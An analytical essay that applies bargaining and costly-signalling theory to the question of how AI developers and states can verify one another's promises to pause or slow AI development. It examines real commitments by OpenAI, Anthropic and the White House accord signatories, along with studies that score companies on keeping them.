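# Verifying a Rival's Stated Intentions in AI Safety Agreements

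## What a promise to a rival contains and why it is hard to believe

AI companies compete for customers, staff and money, and states compete for economic and military advantage from AI. These rivals also promise one another that they will slow down, test models before releasing them, let inspectors in, or refrain from exploiting a lead. Verifying a rival's stated intentions means judging from outside whether the rival means such a promise and will keep it. Most of the theory comes from political scientists who study war and arms control, where enemies have long had to decide how much to believe each other.

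Suppose the best models of two AI developers, A and B, are about equally strong. A announces that it will delay training its next model for six months if B does the same. B replies that it will, provided A really stops. Each has now stated an intention, but neither has yet given the other much reason to stop. Real AI companies face a similar problem. In 2026, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, arguing that competition kept any one lab from slowing down alone.

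### Capability, conduct and intention

A might want to know about B's capability, conduct and intention, and knowing one may not reveal the others. Capability is what B could do: how many chips it has, how good its training methods are, and how soon it would overtake A if it started tomorrow. Conduct is what B does, such as whether it has a large training run under way this week. Intention is what B wants and what it would do if it had the chance, including whether it would keep pausing once it learned that A had really stopped. B's announcement is a claim about its intention, and A has to decide how much to rely on it.

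Even good evidence of what a rival is doing may not show what it intends. Suppose A could see into B's data centres and found little activity. B might be keeping its promise, but it might instead be waiting for a delivery of chips or looking for a fault in its code, in which case A should expect something quite different next month. Similarly, a large stock of idle chips shows that B could restart quickly, but it is very little evidence of whether B wants to.

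How much the recipient of a promise needs to know about its rival's intentions depends on the promise. For a six-month pause, observing the rival's conduct would be nearly enough, if the recipient could watch throughout and respond quickly. Conduct is much less useful for checking a promise not to exploit a lead, because there is nothing relevant to watch until the lead exists, and by then the recipient may be unable to respond.

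### Private information and the commitment problem

The usual starting point for explaining why such promises fail is *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. War harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, yet rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Fearon defended two main explanations for this. Leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, along with a reason to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit themselves to a deal that both sides like. A similar problem arises in AI development whenever both developers would prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

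The first problem is private information, since B knows whether it intends to stop and A does not. Game theorists call B's hidden preferences its type. Here, B is sincere if it wants to keep the agreement and insincere if it wants to exploit it. A can't learn B's type by asking, because B gains if A stops, whatever B itself plans to do. An insincere B will therefore give the same answer as a sincere one. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it without penalty whether it is true or false.

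Fearon proved a version of this for an international crisis. One state is about to make a demand without knowing how willing its opponent is to fight. The opponent can first announce anything it likes without penalty. If the size of the demand depended on the announcement, every opponent, timid or resolute, would make whichever announcement brought the smallest demand, and the announcement would carry no information. So in equilibrium the demand and the risk of war are the same whatever the opponent says (leaving aside equilibria in which the first state picks its demand at random). The result applies to statements made without penalty in a single encounter. A reputation built over many similar encounters can change it, as can a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that has a downside for the sender.

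A rival may doubt even a sincere statement. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to talk that way in any case. Three days earlier the German Secretary of State, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

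Offering proof instead of words can give a rival useful information, as Fearon illustrates with the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought the odds were even. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russian estimate, but the Russians had no reason to believe an announcement without proof, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. AI developers face a similar problem because the records that would best convince a competitor that training has stopped, such as research plans and logs of what each chip is doing, are also the ones the competitor would most like to have.

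The commitment problem is separate, and it would remain even if A could read B's mind. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Both know each other's motives, but without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

When power is shifting, a commitment problem can prevent a deal that would have satisfied both parties. Illustrative numbers in Fearon's model show how. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every round, and each values a gain one round later at nine tenths of the same gain now. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but the rising state's chance will increase to 80 per cent next round and stay there. Each side loses 1 by fighting, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on.

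- An even split for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 to each state.
- A war today is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each state, so both prefer the even split.
- From the next round on, however, the rising state can demand nine tenths of the prize, because the declining state would rather accept one tenth than fight at those odds.
- The best the rising state can offer for peace is therefore the whole prize now and a tenth in each later round, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.9 to the declining state.

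The declining state fights today, for 4, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, and no promise made now can rule them out. It understands its rival correctly, and it would fight even if it expected no attack.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what it would take for the United States to convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the promiser will uphold, and it identifies two obstacles. The first is a shift in power, because the way a government behaves while others can constrain it may reveal little about what it would do once they cannot. The second is a shift in type, because officials leave and those who stay change their minds. The political scientist Robert Jervis made much the same point about leaders in general in *Cooperation Under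 the Security Dilemma* (1978), writing that they "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". A company has the same difficulty, since it has a board and investors and its chief executive can be replaced.

Jervis's article is also the classic treatment of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any country with a coast or colonies had reason to fear such a navy, whatever Britain intended. Developers could face the same problem during a pause. If B keeps a cluster of chips ready in case A cheats, A sees that B could restart within days and prepares its own reserve. Fearon objected that the dilemma by itself does not explain why the parties cannot bargain their way out, and I think his objection applies to developers too.

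Either private information must still keep B from explaining its reserve convincingly, or the commitment problem must keep B from binding itself not to use it.

### How much trust is enough

A small game can express the trust A needs as a number. Two players each choose whether to keep or break the promise, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented for illustration, but their order follows two games that Jervis uses, the Stag Hunt for the sincere player and the Prisoner's Dilemma for the insincere one.

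| The player | Its rival | Payoff if the player is sincere | Payoff if the player is insincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | keeps | 3 | 3 |
| breaks | keeps | 2 | 4 |
| breaks | breaks | 0 | 0 |
| keeps | breaks | −5 | −5 |

The sincere player prefers mutual restraint to winning a race, perhaps because it fears what the race will produce. The insincere player gets a payoff of 4 from exploiting a rival that has stopped, but only 3 from mutual restraint. Both types do worst if they stop and their rival does not.

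Let p be the probability, in the eyes of a sincere A, that B will keep the promise. If A keeps it too, A gets 3 with probability p and −5 with probability 1 − p. If A breaks it, A gets 2 with probability p and otherwise 0. Restraint pays only if

3p − 5(1 − p) ≥ 2p

which comes to 6p ≥ 5, so p must be at least 5/6, or about 83 per cent. This is the trust threshold. It is a demanding one. An A that wants the agreement, and thinks B four times as likely to keep it as to break it, should still break it, since at p = 0.8 restraint is worth 1.4 and breaking is worth 1.6.

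For an insincere player, the same comparison is between 3p − 5(1 − p) and 4p, so restraint would be rational only if p were at least 5/4. No probability is that high, so an insincere player always breaks the promise. It also always makes the promise, because it gains if its rival believes the promise. Therefore, if A thought B was 70 per cent likely to be sincere before B spoke, A should think the same afterwards.

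If A can assume that a sincere B will keep its word, p is the probability that B is sincere. But a sincere B faces the same threshold and has its own doubts about A. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is sincere, and 90 per cent sure that a sincere B trusts A enough to stop. The chance that B stops is then 81 per cent, which is below the threshold, so A should not stop. Jervis noticed that merely voicing suspicion can lead to this outcome, because it makes the others more likely to defect. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail at a pure Stag Hunt, since they could talk it over. He would surely be right if both were known to be sincere, but talking is useless when a state might be insincere.

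The threshold rises with the loss from stopping alone. It would be 1/2 if that loss were 1 instead of 5, and 20/21, about 95 per cent, if it were 20. This fits Jervis's view that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most strongly. States that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see. He cites the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents thought the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead and supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

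People who agree entirely about a rival's character can still have a similar disagreement about AI. If a developer that falls six months behind can catch up, the loss is modest, and repeated dealings give both sides a reason to cooperate. If a small lead compounds into a large one, which Patell and Guest consider possible, the loser may never get a chance to retaliate. Repeated dealings don't help in that case, just as they don't help Fearon's gunslingers, because a dead man cannot shoot back in the next round. Patell and Guest also point out that rivals are unlikely to be certain either that AI can deliver such dominance or that the United States would abuse it. Reassurance then only has to move a rival across its threshold, which is much easier than removing all doubt.

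The table can also represent the commitment problem. A player can be sincere when it makes a promise, but once its rival has stopped or its own lead has grown, it may find that its payoff from exploiting has risen from 2 to 4. Correctly identifying the player's type when it made the promise would not have protected anyone from this change.

### Promises between companies and promises between states

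The same algebra applies whether the players are companies or states, but the payoffs and the evidence each side can get depend on which they are.

Two American companies share a government that could enforce promises between them. In December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other signatories of its AI accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so the government can set deadlines but cannot yet punish a company that misses them. Rival states have no shared authority that can do even this much, and for most purposes neither do an American company and a Chinese one.

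Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated and verified pause. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that his company would not wait for a waiver.

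An allegation does not settle the law, and several current and former antitrust officials have argued that safety cooperation needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their remarks, and notes that the official 2014 guidance on sharing cybersecurity information does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. It advises companies to limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information and to keep their decision-making independent. That advice is awkward for A and B, because "I will stop if you stop" is hardly an independent decision, and the information that would show whether B has stopped is competitively sensitive almost by definition. While the law remains unsettled, cautious companies will tend to make vague, unilateral statements, which are the least useful to a rival.

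Companies can learn what a rival is doing from employees who change jobs, a source of evidence that states mostly lack because defence officials seldom go to work for a rival's ministry. Confidentiality duties limit what these employees may pass on, but a company planning a secret training run must still consider that some of the engineers on it may work for its rival next year. Trade secrets make verification harder, because even an honest company has good commercial reasons to keep a competitor out of its data centres. A refusal to open them is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

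A company that stops trusting its competitor resumes training, but a government in the same position may consider an attack. Patell and Guest worry about a government that expects the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its preferred outcomes indefinitely across every kind of power. They doubt that AI will make this possible, but a government that wrongly believed it would could still strike first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to this danger and puts more weight on the commitment problem. The −5 in the table might stand for a lost market between companies but lost sovereignty between states, which would raise the threshold. Some officials already place their rival far below any threshold. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes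 the view from the US Treasury that "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

In practice the two kinds of promise are hard to separate, because a foreign government may count a private company's capability as its state's. Patell and Guest give reasons why it might. The American government buys AI from private developers, and in 2025 its defence department made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. These ties may grow closer. Rivals may also believe in close ties that do not exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. Yet companies' incentives can diverge from those of their home state, as the Georgetown research centre CSET stresses in its work on signalling intentions in AI. An official in Beijing who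 reads an American developer's pledge will therefore want to know Washington's intentions, which the developer cannot vouch for.

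## Turning a stated intention into a commitment that can be checked

Suppose B tells A, "We will not race." B could then double its chip order and say that its customers need the chips, and A could not show that B had broken its word. For the promise to be useful to A, B has to make it a verifiable commitment, one specific enough that an outsider with defined access could tell whether B kept it. B can do this by specifying whom the promise binds, which act it requires or forbids, what triggers it, what evidence would show a breach, who sees that evidence, by when they must see it, and what happens if B breaks the promise.

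### Rewriting "we will not race"

The word "we" needs a definition. If it covers only B, B can keep its promise while a subsidiary or contractor does the training. A government making the same promise would have to name its ministries, military laboratories and the private developers it answers for, and that list would be much harder to draw up.

"Race" is a worse problem, because it describes a motive as much as an act. B has to replace it with something a log or a meter could record, such as the amount of computation it uses for training. Any such measure leaves something out. B could get around a limit on each training run by splitting one large run into several small ones, so the limit should apply to the total. Even then, B could keep looking for better algorithms, which may take little computation and leave few traces. A should understand that the promise covers large training runs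 but not research.

In the original example, the flaw in A and B's agreement was its trigger. A offered to stop training if B did, and B agreed provided A really stopped. Neither had to go first, so both could keep training forever without breaking their word. Setting a fixed date for the commitments to take effect solves this problem.

A and B should also agree in advance which records would show a breach, because otherwise B can explain away whatever A finds. They also need a rule for missing records. If B loses a week of logs, A can't tell whether it was an accident or a cover-up, but A doesn't need to know if the agreement counts the gap itself as a breach.

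A would like to read the logs itself, but B has good reason to keep them from a competitor. An assessor whom both companies accept could read them and tell A only whether B is over the limit. This might be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's.

How often the assessor should report depends on how fast B could gain from cheating. If four months of secret training would give B a lead that A could never close, a report every six months could come too late, while a weekly one would leave A most of that time to respond. The promise also needs an end date and a notice period, or B could drop it without warning by announcing a new policy, and still claim never to have broken it.

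The simplest consequence of a breach is that A is free to resume training. This requires no court, though legal penalties could be added where the law allows.

With invented numbers, the rewritten promise might look like this:

> From 1 March to 31 August, B, its subsidiaries and anyone who trains AI models on its behalf will together use no more than 10²⁵ computing operations for training. An assessor whom both companies accept will read the usage records of every chip that B owns or rents, and will tell A each Friday whether B has passed the limit. A gap of more than 48 hours in the records counts as a breach. B may change or leave this agreement only with 30 days' notice. If B breaches it, A may resume training at once.

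A would sign the same text with the names reversed. The weakest word in it is probably "training", because the same chips are also used to serve customers and the assessor has to tell the two uses apart. A simple way to find such weaknesses is to give the draft and a set of sample records to two people with no stake in the agreement and see whether they reach the same verdict.

An insincere B could sign this clause too, so A can't tell from the signature what B wants. But A would learn of a breach within about a week, rather than when B's next model comes out.

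### Three real promises under the same test

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a rival "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

It is fairly clear what OpenAI must do under the clause, but not when it must do it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and suggested that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If a rival announced that it had reached this point, OpenAI could answer that the odds were lower, that it was closer to AGI itself, or that the rival was not value-aligned, and no outsider could prove it wrong. To invoke the clause, the rival would first have to convince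 a competitor of how close it was, which it might prefer to keep secret.

It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside, since its new principles left the promise out. Yet the Charter on OpenAI's website still contains the clause. Because the promise has no end date or withdrawal procedure, a rival can't be sure which text to believe.

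Anthropic's best-known promise was the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. The trigger for a pause therefore depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards. Anthropic judged both, but an assessor with access to Anthropic alone could have checked its judgement.

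Anthropic removed some of the detail before it removed the pause. In October 2024 it replaced several specific testing rules, including one on how much computation to spend drawing out a model's full abilities, with more general requirements. It also allowed six months of improvements to accumulate between full assessments, up from three. It said that specific methods went out of date and that frequent testing crowded out thorough testing. This may well be right, and it is a drawback of the procedure above. A number that makes a promise checkable can turn out to be wrong, and whoever made the promise must then follow a bad rule or change the promise.

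Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that made delay depend on competitors. The July 2026 version commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

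- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument. It will then delay until it at least matches their safety measures.

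These commitments leave out the case of a close competitor with poor safeguards, which people worried about a race usually have in mind. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to. A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second commitment.

The same policy contains other promises that are easy to check. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone could tell whether a report was late. It must also note every redaction it makes. If a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions hide important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full text. Most of the policy's firm commitments now concern what Anthropic will disclose, and few concern when it will stop.

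The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a one-page agreement between President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. In the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promises "robust internal controls" on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

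An outsider could find out whether a company has appointed an auditor and a committee. It is much harder to judge whether controls are "robust" or operate "as intended", especially as the company decides what it intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival may never see what they find. The quoted text also has no deadlines.

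One passage comes closer to something an outsider could check. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the victim of a break-in may well notice it. But a break-in would show only that the controls had failed, and the company could still reply that they had been robust.

The larger difficulty for A and B is that a company could keep every quoted commitment and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

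| Question | OpenAI's Charter clause (2018) | Anthropic's original pause commitment (2023) | Anthropic's delay commitments (July 2026) | White House Accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Six signatory companies |
| Which act? | Stop competing and start assisting | Pause training of more powerful models | Delay development and deployment | Set up controls, audits and a board committee |
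| What triggers it? | A rival's values and its odds of success | Anthropic's safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic's view of its competitors | Training and deploying frontier models |
| What would show a breach? | Nothing specified | Tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards | Evidence about competitors as well as Anthropic | A missing auditor or committee, but hardly a weak control |
| Who sees the evidence? | Nobody specified | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases | The company's auditor and board |
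| By when? | No date | Before training continues | No date for a delay, but regular risk reports | No date in the quoted text |
| What follows? | Nothing specified | Nothing that a rival could invoke | Internal investigation and correction | The company fixes the problem itself |

### "We will if they will"

Anthropic's new commitments are conditional promises. The game from the previous section shows their appeal. A player that keeps its promise while its rival cheats gets −5. If A promises to stop only as long as B does, and notices at once when B cheats, A can resume too and get 0 instead.

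How much this helps depends on how well A can see. Let p again be the probability that B keeps its promise, and let q be the probability that A misses a breach until it is too late. A's conditional promise is then worth 3p − 5q(1 − p), while breaking the promise from the start is worth 2p. The conditional promise is the better choice if

p ≥ 5q / (1 + 5q)

If A cannot detect any breach, q is 1 and the trust threshold is still 5/6, so attaching a condition gains A nothing. The threshold falls to 1/2 if A would miss one breach in five, and to 1/3 if it would miss one in ten. Better monitoring can therefore make restraint rational even if A's opinion of B stays the same. This calculation assumes that A never mistakes an honest B for a cheat, which real evidence won't guarantee.

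A conditional promise is also hard for an outsider to check. Suppose an inspector finds A training in May, and A explains that B never stopped. The inspector can't tell whether A broke its promise without knowing what B was doing, which access to A's data centres won't reveal. An inspector can therefore check a conditional promise only if the rival's conduct can be checked too. If both sides make such a promise and neither has to go first, both can also keep their word without stopping.

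Anthropic says it expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether a condition has been met, and will then have to rely on its own judgement. One of its conditions would be hard to check even with full information about competitors. The duty to delay lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so an inspector would have to find out what Anthropic's leaders believed.

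Anthropic's reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This outcome closely resembles the −5 in the game, except that Anthropic counts the harm to the world as well as its own loss.

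Critics objected mainly to what the reasoning implied about the earlier promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He credited the company for admitting this openly, which he thought was better than silently breaking the commitments later.

An Anthropic insider defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author wrote that the policy had always allowed for revision and included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later drop, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied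 that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

These accounts are compatible. The written policy could have let Anthropic back out even though employees sincerely described it as binding, and a rival who listened to the employees would have trusted the promise too much. The collective-action argument is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but it was just as good in 2023. A careful rival might have recognized the commitment problem then, since Anthropic had promised something it could later have strong reasons to abandon.

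Anthropic's board can still change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, and the company does not have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect. A rival that relied on the policy might therefore get no warning.

Anthropic could keep its conditions and still make them checkable by letting someone else decide when they apply. For example, an independent body might certify whether any competitor was close to a highly capable model. Anthropic's policy similarly describes third-party governance of all relevant developers as probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. But competitors would have to give that body access, which Anthropic can't promise on their behalf.

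### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers have tried to measure how well AI companies keep their public promises. Two of the most detailed studies cover commitments from 2023 and 2024. Companies have changed their policies since then, but the studies still show how much an outsider can learn from public evidence.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied eight commitments on safety, security and public trust that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. They broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each indicator, a company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it complied. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent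 and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

A low score in this study doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a zero might mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. This matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but with three indicators, eleven zeros and no full marks, the average can't exceed 21 per cent.) Some of the eleven may have had excellent security and good reasons not to describe it.

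High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also couldn't show whether the promises had changed the companies' behaviour. For instance, every company reported what its models could do, but companies that want to sell a model have good reason to do this anyway.

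The scoring also happened to test the suggestion above, to give two people the same draft promise and records and see whether they agree. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 76 per cent. Since companies earned about half the points, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues consider the agreement substantial, but they say ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main source of the disagreements. A and B would be unwise to stop training under a clause if two careful readers disagreed about how it applied in one case out of four.

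One of the promises companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 was much easier to check. Signatories agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and anyone can see whether a company has published one. Four companies had frameworks when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later counted twelve and named six signatories that still had none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

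Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from established industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33 per cent and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. The researchers call the standard aspirational, but a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. They work for SaferAI, which had contributed to G42's third-placed framework.

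These scores measure what companies wrote down, not whether they kept their promises, but they help explain why that is hard to check. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The history of xAI's framework shows how specific wording helps outsiders check a commitment. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and risks, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities, and xAI dropped the thresholds from the final framework, released in August. Outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had been precise.

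The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more recent conduct. A panel of experts graded nine companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for sharing information was B+, but no company did better than D+ on existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform. The grades also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. They combine many kinds of practice, so a company could improve its grade even if it broke a promise.

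The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A rival should probably give this more weight than the grades, because it can confirm the change itself by comparing the old and new texts.

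## When a costly signal separates a sincere rival from an insincere one

A learns nothing about whether B is sincere from B's signature on the pause clause. A could learn more if B also took a costly step, such as opening its data centres or cancelling a chip order. But Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal need not cost an honest sender anything, provided it would have been costly for a dishonest one.

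### What each type would pay to be believed

A signal separates the types if it costs a sincere sender less than that sender gains from being believed, and costs an insincere sender more than that sender gains. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a sincere B, because A then joins it in a pause, and 30 to an insincere B, because it can then train in secret while A pauses.

| Cost to a sincere B | Cost to an insincere B | Who gains by sending it? | What A learns |
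|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Both | Nothing |
| 12 | 12 | Only an insincere B | If anything, that B is insincere |
| 5 | 35 | Only a sincere B | That B is sincere |

If the signal costs a sincere B and an insincere B 12 each, A should treat payment as a sign that B is insincere. Paying then no longer persuades A, so an insincere B has no reason to pay either.

With these values, no flat price can separate the types. A price has to be above 30 to deter an insincere B, but a sincere B won't pay more than 10. This problem is probably common, because an insincere rival usually gains more from A's trust. In the earlier payoff table, A's restraint was worth 3 to a sincere player and 4 to an insincere one.

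The amount B gives up therefore doesn't show by itself whether B is sincere. If B gave a billion dollars to safety research, it would lose the money whether or not it meant to keep its promise. Giving an assessor its chip records would probably hurt an insincere B more. A sincere B would lose some staff time and risk a leak, a loss of perhaps 5. An insincere B would bear the same loss, but the assessor would probably also discover its secret training run, which might bring the total to 35.

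### How far a signal should move belief

Few real signals separate sincere companies from insincere ones this clearly. Some sincere companies will refuse to open their records because they fear theft, and some insincere ones will open theirs despite the risk of exposure. A can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the evidence should change its belief that a rival is sincere.

Suppose A starts out 40 per cent confident that B is sincere. A would then expect 40 of 100 rivals like B to be sincere and 60 to be insincere.

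- If 90 per cent of the sincere rivals and 60 per cent of the insincere ones would sign a public pledge, 36 of each would sign. When B signs, A's confidence should rise to 36/72, or 50 per cent.
- If 80 per cent of the sincere rivals and 10 per cent of the insincere ones would open their chip records, 32 sincere and 6 insincere rivals would do it. When B does it, A's confidence should rise to 32/38, or about 84 per cent. This is just past the trust threshold of 5/6.

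A's conclusion depends on the ratio between the rates at which sincere and insincere rivals send a signal. Sincere rivals are 1.5 times as likely as insincere ones to sign the pledge, but eight times as likely to open their records. Starting from 40 per cent confidence that its rival is sincere, A needs a ratio of at least 7.5 to reach the threshold. A can only guess the rates, so it has little room for error. If 11 per cent of insincere rivals would open their records, instead of 10, A's confidence would reach only 82.9 per cent and it should keep training.

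Five pledges like the one above would also take A past the threshold, but only if they were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because an insincere company that signs one pledge for the publicity has the same reason to sign the next four.

A refusal can be more informative than a signature, so a pledge that almost everyone signs can still be useful for identifying the few who refuse. Only 4 sincere rivals would refuse, compared with 24 insincere ones, so a refusal should reduce A's confidence that the rival is sincere from 40 to about 14 per cent.

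### Four ways to make a signal costly

In 1997 Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state can sink costs by spending money it will never get back, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. Combining the two distinctions gives four mechanisms. In a 2023 report for CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave examples of each from AI.

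| Mechanism | When does the sender pay? | Does its later conduct change the cost? | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Tools that keep account of the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in more interpretable models |

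A company that ties its hands by promising to test its models faces no penalty if it keeps the promise, but its customers or its government may punish it if it doesn't. This signal is close to ideal because only an insincere company expects to be punished. But it works only if someone would impose a penalty larger than what the company gains by skipping the tests.

A company can't recover the money it spends on a testing facility, whatever it does next. The facility therefore costs a sincere company as much as an insincere one, so the spending alone doesn't prove that a company is sincere.

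Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, but running it is a cost that continues for years. He estimates the running cost of one NATO base at about $260 million a year. A company that agrees to account for its chips also takes on a continuing expense. Quek warns that some installments create a commitment problem, because the sender may stop paying. A company could fund chip monitoring for one year of a promised five and then cancel it. But chip accounting may also reveal a secret training run, which probably makes it much better at separating sincere companies from insincere ones than its running costs would suggest.

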